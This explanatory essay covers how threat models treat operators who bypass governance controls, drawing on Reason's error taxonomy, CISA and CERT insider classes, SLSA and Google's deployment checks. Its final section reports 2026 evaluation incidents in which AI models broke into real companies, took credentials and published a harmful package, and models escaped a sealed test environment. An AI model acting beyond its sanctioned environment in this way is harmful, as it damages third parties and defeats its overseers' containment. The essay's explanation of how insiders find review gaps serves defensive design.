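# Human error and insider misuse: how threat models treat operators who bypass governance controls

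## Error, rule-breaking and sabotage: the actors in a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who might harm a system, what those people can do, and which of them the defences have to stop. Most threat models start with outsiders, such as criminal gangs or hostile governments. But an organisation's own staff can also take consequential actions, like releasing an AI model or changing the software that a bank runs on. A governance control is a rule, review, approval or technical gate that staff must pass before taking the most consequential of these actions. Operators are the people whose jobs let them configure, approve or run the system behind the control. A bypass is any action that takes effect without passing the control that should govern it, whatever the person intended. Anyone writing a threat model also has to decide how to treat operators who bypass controls, and the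 right defence depends a good deal on why they did it.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chat model with a filter that blocks certain requests. Company policy requires a second engineer to review every change to the filter before it reaches production, the live system that customers use. One Friday evening an unreviewed change goes live, and all weekend the filter lets through requests it should block. The log contains one engineer's account name, one release command and an empty field where the reviewer's name should be.

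Several explanations fit that log. The engineer may have had two copies of the filter's code on her machine, one reviewed and one experimental, and released the experimental one by mistake. She may have known the change needed a review, but her reviewer had gone home and a customer was waiting, so she used her administrator rights and planned to get the review on Monday. Or she may have wanted the filter to fail, written a flaw that looks like a typing error, and released it when she knew nobody would look.

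A release operator is someone who can put a model, program or configuration into use. If she releases the wrong copy by accident, she has made an error, which is an unintended bypass caused by inattention, forgetting or a wrong belief about the situation. If she skips a review to help a customer, she has committed a violation, which means knowingly breaking a rule without aiming to cause harm, usually to save time or finish a task. If she plants a flaw, she is a malicious insider, a person who uses legitimate access for theft, sabotage or misuse and may conceal it. The same distinctions could apply to a task developer, who builds the tests and training environments for AI models.

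### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) sets out the terms that safety researchers commonly use for errors by well-meaning operators. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in industry and medicine, separated failures of execution from failures of planning. In a slip, a person carries out a sound plan wrongly, as when an engineer means to type the name of the reviewed folder but types another. In a lapse, she forgets a step, as when she switches to an experimental copy at noon and forgets to switch back. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. She releases what she meant to release, but she wrongly believes that the policy exempts small changes. Mistakes can be rule-based (she applies a familiar rule that doesn't fit) or knowledge-based (she has no rule for the situation and reasons it out badly).

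He separates violations from all of these because they have a different cause. Errors come from problems in handling information, while violations come from problems of motivation. A clearer label on the folder would have helped the engineer who mixed up her copies, but not the engineer who knew which copy she had.

*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of Reason's *The Human Contribution* (2008), distinguishes several cases in which competent people break rules they know. Some violations are routine corner-cutting, as when walkers wear a muddy track across a park because the architect's path goes the long way round. Others are close to unavoidable. British Rail forbade its shunters, the workers who couple wagons, to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. But some couplings were too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed,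 which happened only at the moment of contact, so the only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them. In the railway's last years, an unacceptable number of shunters died between the buffers each year.

Reason's explanation is that rule-writers add a prohibition after each accident. The range of permitted actions shrinks, but the job may still require as wide a range as before. A software company that adds a review step after every outage can likewise end up with no permitted way to release an urgent fix on a Friday evening.

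Reason also observes that breaking a rule need not hurt anyone, and that the fatal step is an error made while breaking it. The engineer who skips her review does no damage if her change is sound, but if it isn't, no colleague will have had the chance to notice. The categories can also combine. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators shut down one safety system after another to finish an electrical test, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor. Reason calls such acts mistaken circumventions, meaning deliberate departures from procedure based on a false belief about the consequences.

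Working around official procedure is also very common. Reason cites a survey of 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, in which 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used their own unofficial notes on how to do the job. The figures deserve some caution because his source is a personal communication, and using private notes does not always break a rule. Still, it would be unreasonable to plan a plant's security as if half its managers were saboteurs. Reason sets saboteurs aside because they intend both the non-compliance and the bad outcome, whereas an ordinary violator intends only the non-compliance.

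### How security guides classify insiders

*Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research literature, found that most definitions of insider threat implicitly assume malice. The best-known collection of cases belongs to CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insiders since 2001. CERT's National Insider Threat Center widened its own definition to include unintentional harm in the sixth edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2018). The seventh edition (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) keeps the wider version, defining insider threat as the potential for someone who has, or once had, authorised access to critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could damage the organisation.

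Gardner and colleagues place each of their more than 3,000 cases on either a malicious or an unintentional scale. The engineer with the waiting customer is hard to classify this way. She acted on purpose, but under an earlier CERT definition, quoted by Homoliak and colleagues, a person is an unintentional threat if no malicious intent lay behind the harmful act, which puts her with the people who made errors. The CERT collection is also a poor guide to how many such people there are, because it includes only incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, and a skipped review that hurt nobody will rarely lead to either outcome.

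The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a finer division in *Defining Insider Threats*. An intentional or malicious insider acts for personal benefit or out of a grievance. An accidental insider causes a risk by mistake, for example by mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. A negligent insider generally knows the security policy and chooses to ignore it, but CISA still classes negligence as "unintentional". Its examples of negligence include ignoring repeated messages to install a security update, which is a choice, and losing a portable drive, which usually isn't. CISA also counts failure to follow maintenance or IT procedures as a possible form of sabotage if the person meant to cause harm, so the same omission can fall into two classes depending on motive.

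Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the agency now warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, alter a model's parameters, or expose sensitive information through AI tools their employer has not approved. Poisoning data is normally sabotage, but someone who pastes a confidential file into an unapproved chatbot is more often busy and trying to finish a task.

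The survey by Homoliak and colleagues reports a typology by Wall (2013) of employees who may leak data without malice. Wall's "underminers" disregard security policy to make their lives easier, and his "over-ambitious" employees deliberately bypass security measures to be more effective. The other types are the socially engineered, whom an outsider has tricked, and data-leakers. The survey also reports a typology by Shaw and Fischer (2005) that includes "samaritans", who hack into a system to fix a problem faster than the approved procedure allows. Underminers, over-ambitious employees and samaritans all commit what Reason calls violations. Oddly, the survey's summary of Reason's work covers slips and mistakes but omits violations.

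### Knowing and wanting

These schemes use different labels, but they sort people by whether they knew they were breaking the rule and whether they wanted the harm.

| What the engineer did | Knew she was departing from the rule | Wanted the harm | Reason | CISA | Gardner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released the wrong copy | No | No | Slip, lapse or mistake | Accidental | Unintentional |
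| Skipped the review for a customer | Yes | No | Violation | Negligent | Unintentional |
| Planted a flaw | Yes | Yes | Saboteur | Intentional | Malicious |

CERT's researchers classify people mainly by whether they meant to do harm, so they put someone who knowingly breaks a rule without malice in the same class as someone who makes a mistake. James Reason focuses more on whether the person knew they were breaking a rule.

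The table leaves out the person who intends harm but breaks no rule. Suppose the company lets senior engineers release changes to the filter without anyone else's approval, and one of them uses that authority to break it. She has bypassed no controls, because she was authorized to take every step. Homoliak and colleagues report Bellovin's view that this kind of misuse, legitimate access for an improper purpose, is the hardest insider attack to detect.

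Neither question works well for a compromised insider, an employee whose access an outsider uses after stealing her account or deceiving or coercing her. If somebody phishes the engineer's password and releases the broken filter in her name, she is unaware of the release and intends no harm, but the thief knowingly breaks the rule and intends the harm. CISA classes an employee who clicks on a phishing link as accidental, which is a fair description of the employee but not of the attacker who now has her access. If the engineer is blackmailed instead, she knows that she is breaking the rule, but it is the blackmailer who wants the harm.

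Controls should be designed around the person directing the action, so a compromised account needs much the same defences as a malicious employee. However, the two differ in how they can be detected. FedScoop's opinion article *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI* points out that an attacker with stolen credentials may at first look just like the employee, and suggests watching for connections to unfamiliar resources. Homoliak and colleagues report a similar contrast between "masqueraders", who use someone else's credentials and may know the systems far less well, and "traitors", who use their own and work with those systems daily. A masquerader is likely to behave differently from the victim, whereas a traitor's malicious activity can look very like her normal work.

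### Average failures and deliberate ones

Intent matters to a designer partly because the remedies differ. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview published through the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says that better training or procedures may prevent honest mistakes, while more engaged workers may be less negligent. To reduce violations, Reason favors making compliance more rewarding over stiffening penalties, with workable procedures that describe the quickest way to do the job. Neither proposal does much about a saboteur, but Reason's seems stronger where the rule itself is the problem, since the shunters' couplings would have been too short however engaged the workers were.

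Accidents and deliberate attacks also call for different ways of judging whether a control is good enough. Böhme and Moore (2013), in *A Brief Introduction to Information Security*, define safety as protection against accidents and security as protection against intentional malice. Average failure rates are often enough to judge safety, because past accidents are a fair guide to future ones, but a person who means harm can study the same data and adapt. Böhme and Moore therefore think game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, suits security better than probability does. They add that security engineers have traditionally taken a simpler approach and prepared for the worst case, by imagining an adversary with extraordinary abilities and calling the system insecure if that adversary has any way in.

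A hypothetical company makes 1,000 changes a year to its live system, 10 of which are harmful through honest error. Its reviewers catch every harmful change they look at, but they have time to review only 95 per cent of changes, which they pick at random. Each harmful change has a 5 per cent chance of going unreviewed, so on average 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 harmful changes pass each year. The chance that at least one passes in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, which many companies could tolerate.

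Suppose one employee wants to do harm. If she submits a bad change without knowing which changes are exempt from review, it has a 5 per cent chance of escaping review, the same as any error. But because she works there, she may find out which changes are exempt, and then she can make sure that hers always escapes. For example, she may discover that the release tool marks a change as exempt as soon as somebody opens it, before they have finished editing. She can then open harmless changes until one is exempt, which takes 20 attempts on average, and put her flaw into that one. Or she may learn that the selection isn't really random and that the unreviewed 5 per cent are the changes released after ten at night.

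Reviewing more changes reduces harm from error but does little to stop an insider who seeks out the changes that go unreviewed. Raising coverage from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the expected number of harmful errors that pass from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. The insider may have to wait longer, but her chance of avoiding review stays the same as long as she can still find the remaining 1 per cent. Selecting changes for review only after she can no longer edit or withdraw them reduces that chance to the share of changes that go unreviewed. This fix has no effect on the error rate, so a company that considered only accidents would have no reason to make it.

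The engineer with the deadline falls in between. She isn't trying to defeat the review, but she chooses which changes skip it, and she'll choose the hurried ones. Suppose staff pick the 50 unreviewed changes this way, and that rushed work goes wrong 4 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Then 50 × 0.04 = 2 harmful changes pass each year, four times as many as under the random draw, even though nobody meant any harm. It is therefore safe to use averages for error only if the people who make the errors don't also decide what gets checked.

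Böhme and Moore's advice is in some tension with the way CERT's researchers now work. Gardner and colleagues define insider risk by likelihood and impact, reasoning that no organisation has the money to prevent every incident. That is hard to dispute, and an organisation that always assumed the worst of its own staff would end up allowing nobody to release anything. One way to reconcile the two approaches is to estimate separately how likely any employee is to attempt sabotage and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Past cases give only limited help with the first estimate. For the second, it is prudent to assume that the saboteur knows where the gaps are, so the 5 per cent from the sampling plan should not be used.

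### Permission to act and power to harm

Common threat-modelling methods can miss the employee who misuses access they legitimately have. In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026) compares nine widely used frameworks and argues that they attend to authorisation but neglect authority. He uses "authorisation" for the check on whether a particular actor may perform a particular action, and "authority" for what the actor can bring about with the permissions they already hold. STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft, includes "elevation of privilege", where an analyst looks for ways someone could do what they have no permission to do. Trike works from a table of who may do what. Beyer argues that an analyst can complete either exercise without ever considering an administrator or release operator who misuses their permissions, or whose account someone else controls.

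The usual analysis of the filter would establish that only engineers with release rights can change it, and might stop there. Beyer would have the analyst also ask "what can this actor cause?" One engineer, acting alone, can switch off the filter for every customer, whether she is careless, hurried, hostile or the victim of a phishing email. That finding suggests changes such as multi-party approval, under which no one can complete the action alone. Beyer adds that mainstream methods don't model people acting together, so an analyst who relies on a second approver should also consider whether the two might collude, or whether someone could deceive the approver with a false display of what they are signing.

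Beyer's comparison is not independent, because he developed TRACE as an alternative at Oak Security, the security firm he works for, and did the scoring himself. TRACE is the only method with full marks on every dimension he scored. He also rates older methods more favourably in his table than in his text, giving partial credit on authority to several of them, including attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. He leaves open whether TRACE finds more real problems in practice. He claims that harmful but authorised actors are the dominant risk in distributed organisations, but he draws on work with blockchain organisations, where a few people's signatures can move very large sums, so the claim may not carry over to a hospital or an AI laboratory. These limits do not undermine the narrower point that a check on permissions cannot reveal how much damage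 a permitted person could do, which somebody has to work out separately.

### What intent does not change

In every version of the story, the filter was down all weekend and customers received the same material, which it should have blocked. The engineer's state of mind did not reduce any harm to them. An estimate of the possible damage can therefore start from what her account can do, before anyone judges her character.

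The first control is often the same too. If the release tool blocks any change to the filter without a recorded review of that exact version, the wrong copy doesn't go out. The engineer with the waiting customer has to find a reviewer or wait until Monday, and the saboteur has to get her flaw past a colleague. A thief with her password faces the same requirement. A FedScoop article argues similarly for dividing a network into segments, so that each user and application can reach only what their role requires, because this limits how far damage spreads when trusted access goes wrong for any reason.

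The designs start to differ when someone asks how the tool itself might fail. To prevent errors, the tool only has to work and be impossible to switch off by accident. To limit violations, the company needs a reviewer on call on Friday evenings, or staff will work around the tool and come to see doing so as normal. To stop a malicious insider, the company must ensure that she can't disable the tool, approve her own change under a second account, or edit the log afterwards.

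## Software release pipelines: SLSA and Google's deployment checks

A company can require a recorded review before every release, but the program it puts on its servers is not the text that the reviewer read. Engineers write source code, which people can read, and save it in a repository, which keeps every earlier version. A colleague reviews the change. A build system then turns the source code into a program that a machine can run, automated tests check it, and somebody deploys it, which means putting it into an environment such as production. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, chapter 14 of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, calls this path the software supply chain and notes that it can be difficult to judge whether a finished program is safe by inspecting the program alone. Anyone who can swap in different code after the review, or copy a program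 straight to production, can release code that no reviewer approved.

### What provenance records

Provenance is a record of where a program came from. For the chat filter in the earlier example, it would name the repository and exact version of the source code, the libraries and tools used in the build, the command that started the build, and the system that ran it. It would also contain a cryptographic hash of the finished program, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature shows which system issued the record and stops matching if someone edits the record. Spradlin and colleagues require the signature and the hash and recommend the rest.

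Investigators are among those who need provenance. If the filter fails on Saturday and the log shows a release on Friday evening, figuring out what the program does from its machine code would take too much work. With provenance, engineers can go straight to the source code and compare it with the previous version.

Provenance can also stop a bad release, but only if the production system checks it. The system first confirms that the provenance record's signature is genuine. It then compares the hash in the record with the hash of the program, because otherwise someone could attach a good record to a bad program. Finally, it compares the record with the company's policy, which might require source code from the official repository. The policy also has to cover any settings an engineer can choose at build time, since a single compiler option can change how a program behaves.

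### One release by three engineers

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades how much people can trust a program's provenance. Version 1.2 has a build track with three levels and a separate source track for the code that goes into the build.

Suppose the company's policy is that the filter in production must be built from the main branch of its official repository, which should contain only reviewed changes. The release tool rejects any program whose provenance doesn't match. An engineer tries to release a version built from a copy on her laptop, which contains a change that nobody else has seen. As in the earlier story, she may be mistaken, hurried or malicious. She may have forgotten a half-finished experiment in her copy, skipped the review because a customer is waiting, or written a flaw on purpose.

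SLSA lists this act as a threat in which an "adversary" copies the official code, changes it locally and requests a build. Spradlin and colleagues describe nearly the same act as an accident by a well-meaning engineer. The build levels can be judged by how each would affect the engineer in all three cases.

### Level 1: a record that anyone can edit

At Level 1, SLSA requires the build process to produce provenance automatically, but doesn't require that provenance to be signed or accurate. An engineer may run the build on her own workstation.

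That is enough to stop the mistaken engineer. Her provenance lists a version of the code that exists only on her laptop, so the release tool rejects the build, and she finds the stray experiment and builds again. SLSA lists this benefit for Level 1, provided somebody verifies the provenance. If the company produces provenance but never checks it, the faulty filter goes live, and investigators can only use the provenance on Monday to see which code was running.

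The hurried engineer gets the same refusal but learns nothing new from it. She could edit the record in a text editor to name an approved version. Some people who would skip a review would balk at falsifying a record, but Level 1 does nothing to make it harder. The malicious engineer has no reason to hesitate. Her false record gets the flaw into production and later leads investigators to innocent code. SLSA's *Security levels* describes Level 1 provenance as useful against mistakes but "trivial to bypass or forge". *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software that runs AI workflows, where automatic checks on which modules a program imports keep developers from bypassing governance by accident but don't stop a determined adversary.

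### Level 2: evasion becomes a deliberate act

At Level 2, the build must run on a shared, hosted platform rather than somebody's workstation, and the platform writes and signs the provenance. The release tool must check the signature. The engineer can no longer release a program from her laptop by editing its provenance, because she can't produce the platform's signature.

The hurried engineer can still ask the platform to build her unreviewed code, but the platform will sign a record that accurately names the branch, and the tool will reject the build because the branch is the wrong one. The tool still stops the mistaken engineer. The hurried engineer now has to either find a reviewer or attack her employer's build service, which a waiting customer hardly justifies.

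SLSA requires a Level 2 platform to have some control that prevents its users from tampering with provenance, but sets "no minimum bound" on how strong that control is, so attacking it might not be difficult. The control is meant to deter people who would face legal or financial risk if they evaded it, such as employees who could lose their jobs. Even a weak control can deter them, because anyone who bypasses it will struggle to explain the bypass as an oversight.

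At Level 1, a false record could come from a careless script or a forger. At Level 2, it probably means that someone has interfered with the platform. However, SLSA requires strong isolation between builds only at Level 3. Without that isolation, files left behind by one build could end up in the next, and the record would name the wrong code even though nobody had lied. An investigator should rule that out before accusing anybody.

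Deterrence also depends on what the attacker has to lose. A malicious engineer who expects to be discovered may give up at this point if she wants to keep her job, but she may not if she has already taken a bribe and plans to flee. An outsider using her stolen password has no job there to lose, so the threat of dismissal is no deterrent.

### Level 3: a hardened platform

SLSA Level 3 is meant to protect against people who aren't deterred by the threat of being fired. The build steps that engineers write must not have access to the key that signs the provenance record. Each build must start in a fresh environment, and no build may influence another, even within the same project. A trusted component of the build platform must generate or verify every field of the record. Forging provenance should then require a vulnerability that most adversaries could not exploit. SLSA recommends Level 3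 for most software releases.

Little changes from Level 2 for the mistaken and hurried engineers, but the malicious one now faces much stronger protection against mislabelled builds. Someone with her stolen password can likewise request builds but not make the platform mislabel them. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and planted software that added malicious behaviour during each build. SLSA cites this as an attack that its higher levels would have made harder. That is the judgement of the standard's own drafters, though it fits how the attack worked.

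| | Mistaken engineer | Hurried engineer | Malicious engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Blocked if someone checks the record | Blocked unless she edits the record | Edits the record and gets through |
| Level 2 | Blocked | Blocked unless she attacks the platform | Must attack the platform, which may be easy |
| Level 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Must find a serious vulnerability or another route |

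If she administers the build platform, she may also be able to log in to a build machine and alter a build in progress. SLSA calls for two-person approval and audit logs to restrain administrators, but leaves those who rely on the platform to judge whether those controls are good enough. If she can edit the release policy, she can add her own repository to the approved list and submit accurate provenance. The remedy is to require a second person to review policy changes.

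Independent rebuilding offers some protection against a dishonest administrator. If the same source code always produces an identical program, a second platform can repeat the build and compare the results. But the two platforms must be independent, and some programs are hard to build identically twice.

The malicious engineer's simplest option may be to put her flaw in the official repository and leave the build system alone. Level 3 provides assurance that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", but it doesn't require the platform to refuse a risky one. If her change gets into the repository without review, her release will still have valid Level 3 provenance. Something similar happened at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with repository access added code that redirected funds to themselves. SLSA lists two-person review as the control that could have caught it.

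### What the source track requires of a second reviewer

SLSA's *Source* requirements cover how code gets into the repository. Version 1.0 dropped this subject, and version 1.2 brought it back with four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can quietly rewrite, with a record of who made each change and when. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own technical rules continuously, and Level 4 requires review by a second person.

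At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The author can be one of the two, but a change from an outsider needs two trusted reviewers.

Further conditions make it hard to satisfy the rule on paper only. The approval has to cover the final version, so if the engineer edits her change after her colleague approves it, he must review it again. This may annoy the hurried engineer when she has only corrected a comment, but it also prevents the malicious one from getting a harmless change approved and then replacing it. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, and the system has to show the reviewer clearly what the change will do.

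SLSA also has a continuity rule for controls that lapse. Suppose an administrator switches off the review requirement, adds her change and switches the requirement back on two minutes later. The organisation can no longer claim unbroken enforcement, and its claim restarts from a later version of the code. This makes the gap visible but not the reason for it, since an administrator rushing out a fix would leave the same gap as one hiding a flaw.

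The standard is less consistent about exceptions. One threat it lists involves a company that exempts documentation from review and identifies documentation by file extension, which lets an adversary submit a malicious program under a documentation file name. The standard recommends removing such exceptions, and it recommends human review even for changes that automated accounts submit. Yet Level 4 allows an organisation to permanently exempt a trusted robot from review, for example to copy code between repositories. No individual may be able to alter the robot's code alone, which reduces the danger, but the exemption is still a good place for an insider to look for a way around review.

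SLSA lists three failures of review as "not currently addressed": two trusted people conspiring, an author deceiving a reviewer with a harmless-looking change, and a reviewer approving without reading. An organisation can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but with diminishing returns. How much each additional approver helps depends on whether they judge independently, as two bank losses discussed later show. Level 4 guarantees only that a second person agreed to the change, so the hurried engineer can meet it within seconds by asking an obliging friend to approve.

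### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google enforces many of these rules with Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the internal system that runs Google's software, including Search, Maps and YouTube, in containers, which package a program with what it needs to run. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, put its volume at more than 4 billion containers a week, a rate at which nobody could inspect releases by hand.

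According to Google, as of May 2024 most of its source code sat in one central repository, and at least one engineer other than the author had to review and approve each change. The build system ran in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who requested builds, and issued signed provenance. The company calls such builds verifiable because others can trace the program to its source code and detect any later alteration.

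The decisive check comes at deployment. Each service has an identity, which its programs use to prove to other services that they may access data. Before Borg's central controller gives a new program the credentials for that identity, it uses Binary Authorization to check the program against the service's policy, and a program that fails the check doesn't start. By default, the policy requires that the code came from an approved place in the repository and that the settings supplied at deployment went through the same review as the code.

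This happens even if the person asking for the deployment has permission to deploy. Google says the aim is to limit what an employee can do alone, whether she is malicious or someone else controls her account. The design is one answer to Beyer's complaint that analysts check permissions without asking how much damage a permitted person could do. All three engineers in the filter example may be allowed to release software, but they would still fail because the code on the laptop is not in the approved place.

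Binary Authorization also produces an audit trail. Google keeps the source code of deployed programs for at least 18 months, even when the engineer never submitted it to the main repository. At least once a day, an automated process checks running programs against current policy and notifies the service's owners of any that no longer comply. This check can expose an unreviewed program within a day of its deployment, but it can't undo what the program has already done.

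The coverage has gaps. A service without access to sensitive data, or in rare cases one with an approved exception, can have a looser policy or turn the system off. Google doesn't always have the same review controls for changes that outside developers make to open-source code. Google also says that iterative development of machine-learning code doesn't lend itself well to human review before deployment. It uses "alternative controls" instead but doesn't describe them, so an AI company copying the scheme would have to design its own.

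Google's first policies reported violations without blocking them. Lees and Chuvakin say this avoided disruption, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now normally enforces the policy almost from the start, after a brief monitoring period to check that the rules are right. Enforcement stops an engineer's mistake before it is deployed. If violations are only reported, the mistake has to be fixed afterwards, and a malicious engineer may do damage before anyone responds.

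Neither account gives figures for how many mistaken or hostile releases the system has blocked. Google put key ideas from its Binary Authorization system into SLSA, so the resemblance between the two is not independent support for either. The case for both rests mainly on their design and on Google's experience running such a system at very large scale.

### One threat table for accidents and attacks

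Google's engineers deliberately put accidents and attacks in the same threat model. Adkins, Huska and Barnason, in *Understanding Adversaries*, an earlier chapter of the same book, define an insider threat broadly enough to include malicious, negligent and accidental acts. Spradlin and colleagues follow them, and say that they consider an engineer who accidentally builds from unreviewed code and an attacker who uses a compromised account "equally". In their tables, "engineer" means a well-meaning insider, and "malicious adversary" covers both hostile insiders and outsiders. Most of their examples fall into pairs that share a control:

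| Well-meaning engineer | Malicious adversary | Control | Limits they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a change with an accidental vulnerability | Submits a deliberate backdoor | Code review, with automated tests for accidents | Collusion, or an outsider with several stolen accounts |
| Builds from a local copy with unreviewed changes | Deploys an altered program that steals customers' credentials | Automated builds from the official repository, with proof at deployment | Emergency overrides |
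| Turns on debugging features meant only for testing | Changes who can read a data store | Review of configuration as if it were code | Some configuration can't be handled as code; collusion |
| Deploys an old version with a known vulnerability | | A policy requiring a recent security scan | |
| | Steals the key that signs software | A key store that only the build system can use | |

Another of their examples combines the two columns. Someone misconfigures the build system so that it accepts code from any repository, and an adversary then uses it to build malicious code. An analyst who handled accidents and attacks in separate documents could easily miss this, because the harm requires both the mistake and the attack.

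The joint table works best where the control examines the program rather than the person. Spradlin and colleagues argue that verifying who started a deployment isn't enough, because that person may be making a mistake or deploying something harmful on purpose. A check on the repository gives the same result in either case, so nobody has to guess the person's motives. They also observe that engineers who would never build a production program from a locally modified copy may readily change a configuration setting without review. If one setting can switch off the chat filter, reviewing settings changes protects against both careless and hostile engineers.

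Even the same control affects people who make mistakes and people who act maliciously differently. Code review reduces how often mistakes get through, while a malicious author has to disguise her change, which takes effort and increases her risk of being caught. A company might reasonably decide that review protects it well enough against mistakes but not against malicious changes.

The joint approach is weaker against an adversary who can choose when to act. Spradlin and colleagues say that a deployment check often has to "fail open", allowing releases when the service that makes the decision is unavailable, so that a fault in the check doesn't bring everything else down. Suppose the service is down for 0.1 per cent of the year, and the company makes 10 harmful errors a year at random times. On average, 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 errors a year coincide with an outage, or one a century. But 0.1 per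 cent of a year is almost nine hours, and a malicious engineer needs only a few minutes of downtime, which she doesn't have to wait for if she can cause an outage herself.

Collusion is the clearest example of a threat that arises only in deliberate misuse. A second reviewer usually helps catch mistakes, though two engineers may make the same one. That protection fails when the reviewer is colluding with the author. More automated testing would reduce accidents but do little against collusion, since the conspirators can see the tests and write a flaw that passes them.

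The table has no clear place for the hurried engineer. None of its examples is plainly about someone who knows that a review is missing and goes ahead to meet a deadline. Calling her a well-meaning engineer groups her with people who would welcome being stopped. CERT's researchers group them the same way. The practical advice at the end of the chapter covers her case without naming it.

Some of that advice concerns error messages, which should explain what was wrong and how to fix it, for example by rebuilding from the correct repository. An engineer can't act on "does not meet policy" alone. Google learned this partly from its own system, which used to look up provenance in a database by the program's hash. Many different builds produce an empty file, and all empty files have the same hash, so the database held millions of records for that hash. An engineer whose file failed the check could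 get an unhelpful message that none of 497,129 records met the policy. Google also abandoned an early policy language because it was too flexible to allow useful explanations.

A clear message also shows a malicious engineer which rule she has failed. This probably does little harm, because an insider can often read the policy anyway, and a control that relies on her not understanding it is already weak. The message helps a hurried engineer more, because she is less likely to look for a way around the check if she can see that the fix takes five minutes. The reasons well-meaning staff bypass controls are better documented in hospitals and factories.

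### Emergency overrides

Engineers sometimes have a good reason to skip the deployment check. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to divert traffic from a failing server when normal review and build might take too long. They recommend an emergency override, which engineers call "breakglass" after the cover on a fire alarm. An override is also needed in case the check itself breaks and blocks every release, including the one that would repair it.

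At Google, the engineer can run unreviewed code by setting an emergency flag on the deployment and submitting a justification. Google logs the details, including her justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both a central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check still looks for programs deployed this way. Spradlin and colleagues add that every override must raise an alarm and that someone must audit it quickly, because adversaries may exploit the mechanism.

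If the chat filter starts blocking harmless requests on Friday evening, an engineer might properly use the override to release a correction. A mistaken engineer might do the same after mistaking a network fault for a filter fault. A hurried engineer might describe her customer's deadline as an emergency. A malicious engineer might wait for a real failure and add a deliberate flaw to the correction. All four could write "filter blocking legitimate traffic, urgent fix" and would leave an account name, a flag, a justification and a copy of the code.

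In ordinary releases, the controls force these people to behave differently from one another. An override lets all of them release unreviewed code with permission, so none of them has to forge a record or break into anything. At Level 2, a false signature points to a deliberate attack, but an override provides no such evidence of intent because every entry in the log can be true.

Auditors have to look for evidence elsewhere. Monitoring records can show whether the filter was failing at the time, which would expose an invented emergency, and the team that owns the filter would probably know. The snapshot can show whether the code does what the engineer claimed. If it corrects the fault and changes nothing else, her motives hardly matter. If it also weakens the filter, the auditor has to tell a planted flaw from a typing error, as the reviewer would have had to, but the flaw may already have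 been live for hours.

Having to justify a bypass in writing may make a hurried engineer realise that she has no good reason for it. The requirement is less useful against a liar, who can easily make up a reason, though a specific claim gives the auditor something to check. Sending the notification to two separate teams is a stronger safeguard, because the engineer can't choose a friendly auditor.

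All this assumes that overrides are rare. Spradlin and colleagues warn that if there are too many, it may become impossible to tell malicious use from legitimate use. A company with five overrides a year can have a senior engineer read every line of each one. With 500 a year, the auditors will start to skim, and a saboteur's entry will sit among 499 others that give similar reasons. Most of the extra entries will probably come from hurried engineers, since real emergencies and saboteurs are both uncommon. Putting a reviewer on call on Friday evenings would therefore help staff meet deadlines and also prevent many of these overrides, making a malicious one easier to spot.

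A company can also restrict what an override permits. It might require consent from a second person on the emergency rota, which is slower than acting alone but still much quicker than the full process. Or it might let one engineer act alone only to restore an earlier version that has already passed review. She could then return the filter to Thursday's code, but not release something new. But the earlier version may contain a known vulnerability, which is one of the threats in Google's table, and some emergencies can't be fixed without new code.

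## AI evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

Google's deployment checks apply when a program goes into use. AI developers also test what their models can do before release, and an error in setting up a test can let a model act on the outside world. This happened to several developers in 2026, when models that were supposed to attack simulated companies broke into real ones because the test environment had an internet connection that the testers did not know about.

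### What staff believed and what the network allowed

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed three such incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which evaluators hide secret information on a simulated network and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, which ComplexDiscovery describes as a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, ran the environments. Anthropic had removed the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure their underlying ability. It says removing them is safe only if the environment contains the model, so the governance control that mattered was isolation from the internet.

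Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic says that neither company knew this. In the most serious incident, a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

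Anthropic looked for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic started reviewing its own tests on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

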